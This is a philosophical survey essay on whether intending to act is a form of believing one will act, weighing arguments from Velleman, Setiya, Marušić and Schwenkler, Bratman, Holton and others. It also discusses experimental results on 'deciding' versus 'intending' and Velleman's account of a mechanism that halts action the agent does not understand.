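When the tennis player tells her sister in June "I'm going to lose on Saturday", she expresses an intention. She also seems to make an assertion, and assertions express beliefs. According to the cognitivist, one sentence can express both because the intention is a belief. Setiya considers this the most powerful argument that intending involves believing.

Marušić and Schwenkler also compare how people express beliefs and intentions. Someone who says "I believe it's raining" suggests that he isn't quite sure, since otherwise he would just say "It's raining". Similarly, "I intend to go to Peter's party" is more guarded than "I'm going to Peter's party". We would expect this similarity if intentions were beliefs.

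Davidson had suggested that perhaps only saying "I will do it", and not intending to do it, implies believing that one will. Marušić and Schwenkler object that this leaves it unclear how anyone could express the intention itself, since "I will do it", the obvious sentence to use, would express only a closely related belief.

Levy offers a way around this objection. On one theory, "I have a splitting headache" is more like a groan than a report, which would explain why nobody asks the speaker for evidence. "I'm going to lose" might express an intention in the same way. Unlike a groan, however, the player's words can turn out to be false. Levy mentions Dorit Bar-On's version of the theory, in which the speaker expresses her state of mind directly but uses a sentence that is true or false. The player could then say something false without having expressed a belief.

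In his second reply, Levy grants that the player makes an assertion, but holds that it may only suggest that she has the belief. Grice called such suggestions conversational implicatures, and a speaker can cancel them. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but one can add "in fact, they all have". "I am going to climb this mountain, but I don't believe I'll make it" sounds odd, so it seems that the speaker can't cancel the suggestion of belief. Levy thinks it sounds odd because we hear the first half as a prediction. He prefers "I intend to climb this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it", which sounds fine.

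But this replaces the sentence the argument was about. Marušić and Schwenkler would say that "I intend to" sounds fine here because it is the guarded form, like "I believe". Levy describes how one sentence could express both intention and belief without the two being the same state, but his example doesn't show that this is the case.

### Planning

Velleman argues that intending to go to Chicago must involve expecting to go. When someone intends to do something, she and other people can reasonably plan on her doing it, and it is reasonable to plan on something only if one expects it to happen. He asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he himself is agnostic about whether he will be there.

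In Marušić and Schwenkler's example, Petra intends to be in Paris in February. She arranges to meet friends there, and books a bicycle tour to Versailles rather than one to Long Island. If she only *wanted* to be in Paris, however badly, she could make no arrangements without being irrational. She might even plan to stay away, if she thought the desire was a temptation. Her intention, like a belief and unlike a desire, settles for her the question of whether she will be in Paris.

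Levy answers that other people can plan on Velleman being in Chicago because he has told them he will be there. This reply can be extended to people he hasn't told. Suppose a colleague sees the trip in Velleman's diary. She can book a table for Tuesday because she knows that he usually does what he intends. She needs to expect him to be there, and his intention is her evidence that he will be. She doesn't need to know whether his intention is itself an expectation.

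Petra cannot explain her plans by saying that she told herself she would go. Levy suggests that she can make tentative plans as long as she believes there is a reasonable chance she will be in Paris. Marušić and Schwenkler agree that people make tentative plans, but say that these go with partial intentions. If Petra fears an airline strike, she will book only rooms that she can cancel. In their view, she intends to fly if there is no strike, and believes that she will fly in that case.

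Firm plans are harder for Levy to explain. If Petra pays for a room that she can't cancel, she seems to think she has more than a reasonable chance of going. But a noncognitivist can accept that she believes she will go, since people usually expect to do what they intend. The argument has to show that they *must* expect it, and Petra's booking doesn't show that.

### Transparency

A friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. Her question is about the future, so his answer should express a belief. But he answers by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, whether he is obliged to attend, what the journey would cost and whether he has other plans that day, rather than by looking for evidence about how likely he is to go. Marušić and Schwenkler, borrowing a term from the philosopher Richard Moran, say that Daniel treats the question whether he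 will go as "transparent" to the question whether to go.

If Daniel's decision and his belief are separate, he seems to need a further step from "I've decided to go" to "I will go". Sarah Paul thinks this step is an inference. The inference would be only as good as his evidence that he carries out his decisions, so he would be irrational to skip it. If his decision is his belief, he needs no further step. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that transparency is best explained by the decision and the belief being identical.

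They admit other explanations. Paul's inference could be so quick and familiar that Daniel doesn't notice making it. Transparency also doesn't show, in general, that two answers are the same state. Clark discusses an example from Gareth Evans, in which you settle whether you believe there will be a third world war by thinking about world affairs. But your belief that there will be a war is different from your belief that you believe it, because the first could be false while the second is true.

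A weak cognitivist can also say that when Daniel decides to go, he directly forms a belief that he will go, and that this belief is separate from the decision. So even if transparency is a reason to reject Paul's inference, it gives little support to the claim that the decision and the belief are identical.

### Knowledge of one's own acts

A person who is opening a window seems to know that she is opening it before she looks. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. If she knows that she is opening the window, she also believes that she is, and Velleman and Setiya think that this belief is her intention. On their view, she has the belief before she looks because she already has the intention, and in favourable conditions the belief amounts to knowledge. If this is the best explanation of practical knowledge, we have a reason to accept cognitivism, the view that intending is believing.

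Levy replies that the explanation covers too much. Cognitivists say that people also have such beliefs about what they intend to do in the future, so their account implies that people have the same kind of knowledge of their future acts. Levy finds this much less plausible. It is hard to be wrong about what one is doing now, because "I am doing it" can be true in unpromising circumstances. Someone can be making bread while she reads the newspaper, since the dough may be rising. A pilot can be flying to Nepal even if a fatal mistake will soon stop him from arriving. A man who picks up a camomile teabag by accident is still making breakfast tea, provided he notices and corrects the mistake.

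A belief about what one *will* do has no similar protection, because a person may forget her intention or change her mind before the time comes. Levy assumes that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning it could not easily have been false, and he thinks beliefs about one's future acts often fail this test.

Cognitivists could limit their explanation to present action, but they would then give up the claim that belief is what all intentions have in common. They could also point out that people know many things about the future. A man can know that his wife will be home at about seven, even though a thief might steal her car. Levy accepts that someone on her way to the cafeteria may know that she will have soup. But he doubts that someone who intends to visit a particular café when she is next in Paris knows that she will. He thinks it would be ad hoc to apply the cognitivist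 account only to the safer cases.

That criticism seems too strong. Cognitivists say that every intention involves a belief, not that every intention amounts to knowledge, and beliefs about trains or the weather can also be safe or unsafe. Levy's points about present action show why the bread-maker's belief is hard to falsify, but not how she comes to have it without looking, for which cognitivists at least offer an explanation.

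### Coherence

It is irrational to intend to do two things that one believes one can't do together, or to intend an end without intending what one takes to be the necessary means. Harman, Velleman and Setiya each try to explain such requirements on intention by the requirements on belief.

Suppose a woman intends to be in Lisbon at noon on Friday and also intends to be in Leeds at that time, although she believes that she can't be in both. If intending involves believing, she also believes that she will be in Lisbon and that she will be in Leeds. Her beliefs are then inconsistent, which explains what is wrong with her intentions without a separate rule about intentions.

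Setiya gives a similar explanation for means. Suppose the woman has given up on Leeds, but her passport has expired. She knows that she won't get to Lisbon unless she applies for a new one, and that she won't apply unless she now intends to. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. She believes that she will go to Lisbon.
2. She believes that she will go only if she applies for a passport because she now intends to apply.
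3. So, unless she gives up one of these beliefs, she should believe that she will apply because she now intends to.

This is an ordinary requirement to accept the obvious consequences of what one believes. But the practical requirement is that she *intend* to apply, and the third step requires only that she believe that she will apply because she intends to.

Bratman's 2009 reply relies on this gap, since people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the woman thinks she decided last week to apply, when she only considered it. She believes that she will go to Lisbon, that she will go only if her intention to apply leads her to do so, and that she has this intention and will apply. These beliefs are coherent, although she is wrong about having the intention. But her intentions are not coherent, because she intends to go to Lisbon and doesn't intend to take a step she believes is necessary.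 The requirement on her intentions therefore can't simply be a requirement on her beliefs.

A strong cognitivist might say that her belief that she will apply *is* an intention to apply. But on Velleman's definition, an intention represents itself as what will make the agent act, whereas her belief is about the effects of a decision she thinks she made last week. The cognitivist could instead add a requirement not to be wrong about one's own intentions. Yet a mistake about what one decided last week seems no more incoherent than a mistake about where one left the car.

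The cognitivist might do better to say that the woman is mistaken rather than irrational, since nothing is wrong from her own point of view. That is a plausible assessment of *her*, but her intentions are still at fault, and the argument was supposed to explain that fault.

Marušić and Schwenkler accept that the requirements on intentions don't follow from those on beliefs. Since they distinguish practical from theoretical reasoning, they don't need to derive one set from the other. They argue for cognitivism from another of Bratman's claims, that intentions and beliefs should fit together into "a consistent model of one's future". One can rationally imagine rain while believing that the sun is shining, because what one imagines doesn't have to be true. But if an intention has to be consistent with one's beliefs, they argue, then, like a belief, it must be correct only if it is true.

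But an itinerary that puts someone in Lisbon and Leeds at the same time is bad because nobody could follow it, not because it is a false report. Bratman could say the same about plans. A plan that conflicts with a person's beliefs can't succeed if those beliefs are right, which is reason enough for her to avoid it.

### Clark and Schwenkler on being going to act

Several of these arguments require only that intending bring a belief with it, which is Clark's view. He identifies the intention itself with a state that he calls "being going to" do something, but a person in this state intends to act only if she also believes that she will. Things other than people can be in a state like this, as when pasta is going to boil over until the cook turns down the heat. A person who doesn't know that a rattlesnake is there can be going to step on it, but she doesn't intend to, because she doesn't believe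 that she will. In Clark's view, Anna doesn't intend to end her affair, because she believes that she will end it but was never going to.

The belief must also be "directive", like the tennis player's in June. Clark shows why with an example aimed at Grice. An employee longs to tell his boss what he thinks of him but doesn't intend to, because he needs the job. He also knows he can't restrain himself forever, so he infers from his desire that he will do it one day. His belief is based on his desire, but he is only predicting the outburst.

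Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, first suggests an improvement to Clark's view. Suppose a boxer takes a bribe to go down in the third round and believes that she will. She would be too frightened to throw the fight, but she is going to go down anyway because her opponent is better. She seems to meet both of Clark's conditions without intending to go down. Schwenkler proposes that, for her to intend to go down, the reasoning behind her belief must also be what makes the belief true.

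He then objects that a person can intend to do something she was never going to do. Suppose a woman has decided to drive to the beach and doesn't know that repairs have closed the only bridge. She is fully committed to going, so she intends to go, but she could never have gotten there.

Clark could point out that afterwards she will naturally say, "I was going to go to the beach, but the bridge was closed." Schwenkler accepts this but says this way of speaking works only in retrospect. Beforehand, someone who knows the bridge is closed can't say that she is going to go to the beach, only that she intends to or thinks she is going to.

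Clark might answer that the woman is going to go *if the bridge is open*. Schwenkler replies that this differs from saying that a damaged tree is going to fall if there is another storm. The tree isn't yet going to do anything, whereas the woman has already committed herself to a conditional course of action. We can understand how she is already going to do something conditional only if we think of her as intending it, and intention is what Clark wanted to explain by means of "being going to".

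This is a serious difficulty for Clark, though it depends on how people use a common English phrase, and Schwenkler admits some discomfort about relying on that. Clark could appeal instead to a state that inclines the woman to drive to the beach, which she could be in whether or not the bridge was open. He would then need to say how that state differs from a strong desire.

Schwenkler also has to explain Anna, who seems to have the belief without the intention. He argues that her belief is as weak as her intention. Someone may sincerely say that she trusts a friend but refuse to rely on him when it matters, which shows that she didn't strongly believe he was trustworthy. Similarly, Anna may tell herself that she will end the affair, and then buy expensive tickets for a trip with her lover. She has found no new evidence about what she will do and no new reason to continue the affair. She has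 only admitted what she was going to do all along, so Schwenkler concludes that she never strongly believed she would end it.

This explains the case in which Anna buys the tickets. But she might refuse the tickets, tell her sister that the affair is ending and give up the flat where she meets her lover, and still never try to end it. She would then be relying on her belief in several ways, at some sacrifice, and it would be harder to call the belief weak. Schwenkler could say that in this case Anna does intend to end the affair but loses her nerve each time. That seems reasonable, but Clark could still ask what makes it true that she intends to end it if nothing in her was ever going to make her try.

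### Radical cognitivism

Velleman, Setiya, and Marušić and Schwenkler all leave something practical outside belief, such as desires or reasons for acting. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, tries to avoid this. He accepts that desires and reasons for acting exist, but on his view desires are also beliefs, reasons for acting are a kind of evidence, and the only basic rules of reasoning are the ones that govern belief.

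According to Ratoff, what we ordinarily call choosing the means to an end is inferring the causes of an event we expect. Suppose a man deciding what to have for lunch predicts, from long experience of himself, that he will eat a burrito. He then infers the most likely causes of his eating one, which are that he walks to the food truck, buys a burrito and bites into it. The reasoning continues unconsciously until he predicts how his muscles are about to contract, and this prediction makes them contract.

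The theory's attraction is that it needs only one basic kind of mental state and one basic set of norms. Ratoff notes that the theory may also follow from a view in cognitive science that all the brain does is make predictions and reduce their errors, although researchers disagree about whether it follows.

The theory makes it difficult to distinguish what a person intends from what she only foresees. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that Petra intends to fly to Paris but only foresees that her flight will contribute to global warming, because practical reasoning supports her belief that she will fly, while evidence supports her belief about the warming. Buying a ticket is part of her plan, as a means of getting there, while the pollution is an effect she expects. Ratoff can't use this explanation because he holds that evidence supports both beliefs.

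Ratoff considers saying, as Velleman does, that an intention represents itself as the cause of the act. But Bratman described a pessimistic actor who believes that he will stumble over his lines because he believes it. The actor's belief represents itself as the cause of his stumbling, yet he doesn't intend to stumble. Velleman can answer that the actor has no desire for his belief to come true. Ratoff doesn't want to rely on desires as a separate kind of state, so he makes the content of the belief more complicated. He defines intending to do something as believing that one will do it intentionally because that very belief puts one under rational pressure to do it intentionally.

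The definition would be circular if "intentionally" meant "with an intention". Ratoff avoids this by saying that a person acts intentionally when the act results from her planning how to do it and goes as she planned. He then explains planning as inference about causes. The actor doesn't think he needs to plan how to stumble, so his belief is not an intention.

Ratoff's definition deals with the actor, but it requires someone who intends to eat a burrito to have a belief about the rational pressure that this very belief exerts. That seems too sophisticated for many people, when Velleman's definition already seemed too sophisticated for Anscombe's cat. Ratoff also has to make an exception for the predictions that move the muscles, because nobody plans how to contract a muscle.

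The shopper with the two tins of soup is another problem for this theory. If her evidence favours neither tin, then by the rules of belief she should suspend judgement about which one she will take, and on this theory she would then take neither. Ratoff suggests that the evidence may never be exactly balanced. That may be true, but the shopper can sensibly take a tin without having noticed any evidence about which one she will take.

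The theory also seems to tie what a person has reason to do too closely to what people have done in the past. Ratoff says that someone's reasons for pursuing an end consist of a certain kind of evidence that she will pursue it, drawn from what she and others have pursued before. A man who has spent every evening for ten years drinking for its own sake has a great deal of evidence that he will drink tonight, but it would be strange if this gave him a strong reason to drink. Ratoff can appeal to what other people pursue, such as their health, but he would need to explain why their history should outweigh the man's own as evidence of what the man will do.

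### The argument from Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could easily be true. It is just as absurd to think it. In *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, Peacocke (2018) looks for a similar absurdity about intention and uses her failure to find one as evidence that intentions are not beliefs.

Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining," is absurd because in judging that it is raining one takes up the belief one then denies having. If intentions were beliefs, some judgement should amount to deciding to do something, and it should be absurd to combine that judgement with a denial that one has the intention. The obvious candidate is the judgement "I will do it," which would make "I will do it, but I don't intend to do it" absurd. But "I will die, but I don't intend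 to die" has the same form and is not absurd.

Peacocke tries to improve the example by using acts that nobody can do unintentionally, such as marrying. "I will marry, but I don't intend to marry" is still not absurd, because the speaker may expect to form the intention later. The present-tense version, "I am marrying now, but I don't intend to marry", is absurd, but unlike Moore's sentence, it can't be true. After examining other candidates, Peacocke concludes that no judgement amounts to deciding to act, and that this suggests intentions are not a form of belief.

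Levy instead uses Moore's paradox to ask whether intending requires belief at all. If it does, "I am going to do it, but I don't believe I will" should be absurd to think as well as to say, even when the first half expresses a decision. Levy finds this unclear because of cases like Bratman's absent-minded man, who intends to stop at the store without believing he will.

Marušić and Schwenkler have a good reply to Peacocke. On their view, an intention and a prediction can have the same content and differ only in the reasoning that supports them. When the tennis player says in March "I will lose, but I don't intend to", she makes sense, because she bases her belief on the state of her knee. If she said the same words in June to announce her decision to throw the match, they would be absurd. The sentence alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning she has used, so we shouldn't expect it to be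 absurd whenever anyone says it.

Peacocke could answer that this makes the absurdity depend on whether the player is announcing a decision, and so it comes from the decision rather than from any belief. A strong cognitivist will say that the decision is the belief, so the example can't settle the matter without a separate argument about what deciding is.

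## Cases where intention and belief come apart

If intending to do something is believing that one will do it, nobody can intend an act while doubting that she will perform it. Weak cognitivists are committed to this too, so noncognitivists look for apparent counterexamples. Strong cognitivists also have to account for cases in which someone believes she will do something but doesn't intend to.

### Ten carbon copies

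Davidson imagined a man who presses hard with his pen to make ten legible copies through carbon paper, but has no confidence that he is succeeding. If he is in fact making ten copies, Davidson said, he is certainly making them intentionally.

The easiest reply is that the man intends only to press hard, or to try to make ten copies, and he believes that he is doing that. Velleman can add that making ten copies is the man's goal but not what he has decided to do. Cognitivists who give this reply must allow that people sometimes do things intentionally without having intended to do them. That seems acceptable, since a darts player who aims at the bull's-eye and hits it does so on purpose, even if beforehand she would have said only that she was going to aim at it.

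In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) gives another reason to doubt that the man intends to make ten copies. He points out that the man can't seriously decide, or sincerely promise, to make ten copies in one attempt, because that isn't entirely up to him. If the man could check the bottom sheet and rewrite the letter, he could promise ten copies by lunchtime, but then he would have little reason to doubt that he would make them. So the example doesn't clearly show that someone can intend to do what he doubts he will do.

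### The fallen tree and the bookstore

In one of Bratman's examples, a man intends to move a fallen tree from his drive, though he isn't sure he can. In the other, an absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows he may forget and ride past.

The man with the tree is like the man with the carbon paper. He is sure that he will push, and doubts only that the tree will move, so a cognitivist can say that he intends to try. But if the cyclist forgets about the bookstore, he won't try to stop. He doubts that he will try as much as he doubts that he will succeed, so the cognitivist can't give the same reply about him.

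A cognitivist might say instead that the cyclist's intention is conditional, and that he intends to stop *if he remembers*. Marušić and Schwenkler suggest a test for this in *Agency and Evidence*. Someone who decides to run a marathon normally intends to run only if she isn't injured, even if she doesn't say so, but her intention isn't conditional on still feeling like it on the day. They say the difference is that an injured ankle would give her a reason not to run, whereas simply wanting to stay in bed would not. Forgetting about the bookstore doesn't give the cyclist a reason to ride past it, so by this test his intention isn't conditional on his remembering. This seems right, because if he gets home without stopping, he will think he failed to do what he intended.

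Marušić and Schwenkler would also expect the cyclist to do something about his memory, just as a runner who thinks she may get cold feet could spend the week before the race watching films about running. If he writes "books" on the back of his hand, he may well come to believe that he will stop. But if he just sets off, it still seems natural to say that he intends to stop and doesn't believe that he will, which makes him a better counterexample than either of the other two men.

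### Partial intentions

Holton suggests that Bratman's examples involve partial belief, and that there may be matching partial intentions. According to the abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, his paper "Partial Belief, Partial Intention" (2008) argues that philosophers posed the question badly by asking only whether intending requires all-out belief.

In one example, a man has overdue library books. He plans to return them, but he also plans to renew them online, so he packs both the books and his laptop. If these were all-out intentions, they would conflict, since he has no reason to do both. Yet his plans seem sensible. Partial beliefs work similarly. Someone can be 99.9 per cent confident of each ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery that it will lose, without being at all confident that they will all lose. Similarly, the man can partly intend to return the books and partly intend to renew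 them without intending to do both.

Holton, as quoted by Marušić, defines an intention as partial if the person has at least one other intention designed to achieve the same end. Otherwise it is all-out. The man with the fallen tree has a partial intention if he also plans to ring a tree surgeon. But if the cyclist has no other plan for getting his book, his intention is all-out, even though he doubts that he will carry it out. This is no problem for Holton, who isn't a cognitivist. According to a review of his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that intending to do something entails at most a partial belief that one will do it if one tries.

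Marušić thinks partial intentions are more useful to cognitivists, who can say that someone who only partly believes he will do something only partly intends to do it. He would drop the requirement of an alternative plan, since a thing can be partial because it is unfinished. The cyclist could then have a partial intention. But he isn't wavering about whether to stop, and only his doubt suggests that his intention is incomplete. A cognitivist who calls the intention partial only because the belief is partial is assuming the link between intention and belief that the example was meant to test.

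Some cognitivists, including Setiya, suggest that intending may require only a partial belief. The cyclist presumably has one, since he thinks there is some chance he will stop. But this makes cognitivism less useful. If Petra thought she had only a modest chance of getting to Paris, her belief would not explain why she can pay for a room she can't cancel.

### Deciding against the odds

Marušić is mainly interested in people who doubt they will stick to their decisions. In his central example, a smoker decides to quit. He throws away his cigarettes, tells his family he won't smoke any more and moves a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But he has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. He has no record of his own to go on and no special incentive, such as a baby on the way, so he has no reason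 to think he will do better than other people. What should he believe about whether he will smoke again?

If he believes he won't smoke, he goes against his evidence. His doctor, who knows as much about his situation as he does, should think it likely that he will fail. But if he agrees with the doctor, he can't sincerely tell his family he won't smoke, and it is hard to see why he would change the reservation. People who promise to stay married for life, knowing the divorce rates, have the same problem.

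Marušić presents this as a conflict between two principles. One is that we shouldn't believe something if we have evidence that it is likely to be false. The other is that nobody seriously decides to do something without believing that she will do it. In his sense of "likely", a belief can be likely to be false even when it is more likely to be true. For example, if a train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that it will be late is high enough that we shouldn't believe outright that it will be on time.

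He considers several ways out before giving his own:

- **The smoker could decide only to try.** If trying means not lighting a cigarette even when he badly wants one, it is as difficult as quitting, and he has the same problem. If it allows him to smoke whenever he really feels like it, he has decided on hardly anything.
- **He could have a degree of belief that matches the odds.** But nobody can sincerely say that a train will be on time if he is only 66 per cent confident that it will be, and a sincere promise surely needs at least as much confidence as a sincere assertion.
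- **He could know that he will quit because he is the one who has decided to.** Marušić replies that evidence can take such knowledge away. Someone who has done a long calculation correctly may know the answer, but not once an equally good mathematician has reached a different one.
- **He could avoid making the decision.** Velleman comes close to recommending this when he says that people aren't entitled to intend something unless they have reason to believe that they will do it if they intend to. Marušić objects that this would rule out too many important decisions, such as deciding to save for a house. It also doesn't tell someone who has already decided what to believe.
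- **He could take it for granted that he will quit, without believing it.** You might lay a place at dinner for a friend who probably can't come, but you couldn't sincerely promise your son that she would be there.
- **He could intend to quit without believing that he will.** Marušić thinks that if he also believes he will probably fail, he is irrational, because he can't sensibly act both as if he will quit and as if he probably won't.

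The last objection is less convincing than the others. Someone serious about quitting smoking might cancel his regular cigarette order and also find out where to get help if he relapses. Doing both seems more sensible than doing only one.

Marušić concludes that the smoker should believe that he will quit, as long as quitting is up to him and he has good enough practical reasons to decide to quit. In Marušić's sense, something is up to a person if she could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, since she may do her best and still lose to better candidates. Quitting is up to the smoker, however unlikely he is to manage it. The doctor has to predict whether the smoker will smoke again, but the smoker can decide whether to, and his belief should depend on the reasons for his decision.

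An obvious objection is that this lets people ignore evidence about themselves. Marušić replies that the smoker still needs the evidence to decide whether quitting is worth the effort and how to go about it, but should not infer from it that he will probably fail. He accepts that this means giving up some self-knowledge. He defends Saint Peter, who insisted that he would not deny knowing Christ even after Christ predicted that he would. Marušić admits that this is uncomfortable to say, but he thinks Peter was right not to believe the prediction, because it was up to Peter whether he denied Christ and it mattered immensely that he not do so.

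Marušić's reply to the objection is only partly successful. He calls an act "difficult" when the person is likely to fail at it. So the smoker has to know that quitting is difficult to plan well, but must not conclude that he is likely to fail. Suppose an insurance company offers him a cheap policy that becomes void if he ever smokes again. If he believes that he never will, the policy looks like a bargain. A good friend would tell him to pay more for an ordinary policy, because he may well start smoking again. It is hard to see how he could follow this advice without believing what Marušić tells him not to believe.

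The smoker's case doesn't show that intentions are beliefs. Marušić allows that a person might decide to do something without believing he will, though he thinks such a decision wouldn't be serious. He also thinks noncognitivists should accept his answer, because if it is rational to intend to do something, it is rational to believe that one will. This is a claim about what people ought to believe, given what they intend. Holton similarly concludes that the main relations between intention and belief are normative, which allows for people like the cyclist, who have one without the other.

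### Foreseen side effects

A woman who decides to walk to work knows, and therefore believes, that she will wear down her shoes, but she doesn't intend to. A strong cognitivist therefore has to say what is missing from her belief.

Velleman's definition requires an intention to be an expectation that Holton describes as "motivated by a desire" for its fulfilment. This requirement seems to explain why the woman doesn't intend to wear down her shoes. She expects to wear them down because she knows that pavements wear down leather, and she would expect it for the same reason even if she hated the shoes and wanted an excuse to replace them. So the requirement excludes welcome side effects as well as unwelcome ones. The requirement that the belief be self-fulfilling also helps to exclude them, since expecting to walk gets her walking, but expecting to wear down her shoes doesn't seem to wear them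 down any faster.

Velleman claims that people are inclined to do what they expect to do. If a woman walking to work expects both to get there and to wear down her shoes on the way, this claim seems to give her an extra motive for both. She should then be slightly inclined to scuff her heels if the pavement turns out to be unusually smooth, which is absurd.

Velleman can reasonably answer that she wants to understand what she is doing, and that thinking about her shoes doesn't help her understand why she is walking to work. But he would then be distinguishing what she intends from what she merely foresees by her reasons for walking, rather than by whether a desire produced her belief. That brings him closer to Marušić and Schwenkler's explanation of why Petra intends to fly but only foresees the pollution.

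### Whether people can decide on what they don't intend

Side effects also raise a question about decisions. If the woman thinks about her shoes and decides to walk anyway, has she decided to wear them down? Many philosophers hold that deciding to do something is the same as forming an intention to do it, so they would have to say that she hasn't. In 2016, the philosopher McGuire challenged this view by asking ordinary English speakers about a similar case.

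In McGuire's story, the chairman of a company learns that a new programme would increase profits but also CO₂ emissions. He wants the profits but not the emissions, because the company has a good environmental reputation. After careful thought, he starts the programme, and both profits and emissions go up. McGuire asked one group whether the chairman *decided* to increase emissions and another whether he *intended* to. The first group was more inclined to say yes.

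In *Deciding Without Intending* (2020), Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues followed this up with five experiments on adults in the United States. In the first, 209 people read the same story and rated both statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Among those who saw the statement about deciding first, the average rating was 5.87 for deciding and 3.63 for intending. In the opposite order, the averages were 5.43 for deciding and 4.28 for intending.

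People who agreed that the chairman decided to increase emissions might have meant only that he knew his decision would increase them. The second experiment therefore asked people whether it was better to say that the chairman decided to start the programme and *knew* that it would cause environmental damage, or that he decided to start it and *decided* to cause the damage. They made a similar choice about what he intended. Almost everyone preferred "knew" both times.

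But people can prefer one description and still think the other is true. In the third experiment, participants could select every description that applied to the chairman. In the fourth, they answered what he decided to do and what he intended to do, with both "start the program" and "increase emissions" available as answers to each question. The fifth used five different stories. In one, Mike drives to a work dinner by a route with a view of the sunset, knowing it will make him late. Participants answered yes or no to whether he decided to arrive late and whether he intended to.

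| Experiment | Participants | Said he decided | Said he intended | Said he decided but did not intend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: choose the better description | 104 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 3: select all that apply | 106 | 61 | 14 | 49 |
| 4: "start the program" also offered | 105 | 43 | 23 | 24 |
| 5: five different stories | 261 | 191 | 124 | 79 |

Nolte and colleagues conclude that "deciding" and "intending" are not synonymous in ordinary language. People were more willing to say "decided" than "intended" in every experiment, though in the second the difference could have been due to chance. Nolte and colleagues describe the fourth experiment as mixed, because most participants said that the chairman had neither decided nor intended to increase emissions, and the difference between the two words was not significant in the full statistical model. Elsewhere they overstate their results by writing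 that people are "overwhelmingly inclined" to attribute deciding without intending. In the fifth experiment, only 30 per cent of participants did so, while 43 per cent attributed both.

The wording of the question is also a problem. In a footnote, Nolte and colleagues explain that the view they are testing is about "forming an intention" to do something, which does not mean the same as "intending" to do it. But they asked participants whether the chairman *intended* to increase emissions, and never whether he formed an intention to.

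Even with better wording, experiments like these would mainly show how people use the word "decide". The chairman considered the emissions and accepted them as part of what he was choosing, and people may say that he decided to increase them because they want to hold him responsible. A philosopher who uses "decision" for the event that produces an intention can agree that the everyday word is broader, and still say that the chairman made one decision, to start the programme, which produced an intention to start it.

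The results don't clearly favour either side in the dispute about belief. The chairman and Mike both believed that the side effect would happen, and in the third experiment 80 of the 106 participants said that the chairman *knowingly* increased emissions. A cognitivist might take this as a sign that people connect deciding with believing. It doesn't support strong cognitivism, which says that the belief formed in deciding is an intention, because as the participants use the words, the chairman decided to increase emissions, and believed that he would, without intending to.

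## A mechanism that holds back action the system does not understand

If a decision is a belief, something has to connect the belief to the person's movements. Velleman proposes a mechanism that holds back behaviour until the person understands it. He introduces this part of his theory, which is missing from the disputes about intention and belief, with the example of a man who is walking along a familiar street, finds that he can't say what he is doing, and stops.

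The man still knows which street he is on and that he is walking along it. If he then remembers that he was going to the chemist to buy medicine for his daughter's cough, he sets off again. On Velleman's view, the same mechanism operates when people act normally, but they rarely notice it because they usually know what they are about to do.

### How the mechanism works

The man has motives for several kinds of behaviour. He is worried about the cough, he is tired, and it has begun to rain. He also has a conception of himself, which includes beliefs about these motives, his habits and his circumstances. The mechanism in effect tests whether he has a description of what he is about to do that explains it by his motives and circumstances. The behaviour goes ahead once he has one, and until then he stays where he is.

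His inclination to know what he is doing both holds him back and leads him to do what he expects to do. While he has no particular expectation about what he will do, any action would leave him wondering what he was doing, so the inclination counts against every action. Once he expects to go to the chemist, it favours going there, just as it favoured the salad in the café. This is why, as Velleman told Dancy, an agent does nothing until he knows that he is going to do it.

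The halt can't be an action of this kind. If it were, the man would have to know he was going to stop before he could stop, but he stops because he doesn't know what he is doing. The halt has to happen to him, though he may understand it a moment later ("I've stopped because I've forgotten where I was going").

But the example has a simpler explanation. A man who has forgotten his destination doesn't know whether to turn left at the next corner, and every step may take him further from where he needs to be. That would be enough to stop him even if he had no interest in understanding himself. A cook who forgets why he is stirring a sauce probably keeps stirring, because it does no harm and the sauce might burn if he stopped. Velleman could reply that the cook still knows he is making a sauce, which explains the stirring well enough. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need someone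 who had no idea why he was doing something but risked nothing by continuing, and it isn't obvious that he would stop.

### What counts as understanding

When the walker stops, he still has a label for his behaviour, "walking along the High Street", which might satisfy a passer-by who asked what he was doing. He also knows some of its effects, such as getting closer to the station. But Velleman requires him to know why he is walking, which means seeing his movements "in an explanatory context of motives and circumstances". Velleman relied on the same requirement in his replies to Dancy about the unneeded shoes and the torturer.

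The walker stopped even though he could label what he was doing, so a label isn't enough. But the explanation can't need to be complete either, or nobody would ever move. The man starts walking again once he can think "I'm going to the chemist because she has a cough", although this doesn't explain why he is on foot or why he didn't go yesterday. It is hard to say how much explanation is enough, which makes the mechanism difficult to test. If a critic finds someone acting without much understanding, a defender can always reply that it was enough for the purpose.

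Velleman uses this requirement to separate two processes that he thinks Davidson treated as one. A desire and a belief can move someone without him responding to anything as a reason. When he acts for a reason, he is also moved by his understanding of the motive. In one of Velleman's examples, a person's tears may come involuntarily, but he may then see what there is to cry about and have a cry for that reason, knowing what he is doing. The behaviour starts before the understanding does, so the mechanism must be able to take over behaviour already under way as well as hold back behaviour that hasn't begun.

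### Whether the aim is a desire or a drive

In his early work, Velleman treated the wish to know what one is doing as a desire, a motive comparable to hunger or worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since relaxed this view, and the wish is better thought of as a drive built into the structure of a person's cognitive system. *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency* (Schapiro 2014) quotes him as saying that people have a "voracious appetite" for understanding things. He thinks they naturally apply it to themselves, since they are among the things they encounter.

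Velleman now holds that the built-in drive belongs to the person himself. Since 2004, he has rejected the view that it is merely a design feature of some system inside the person.

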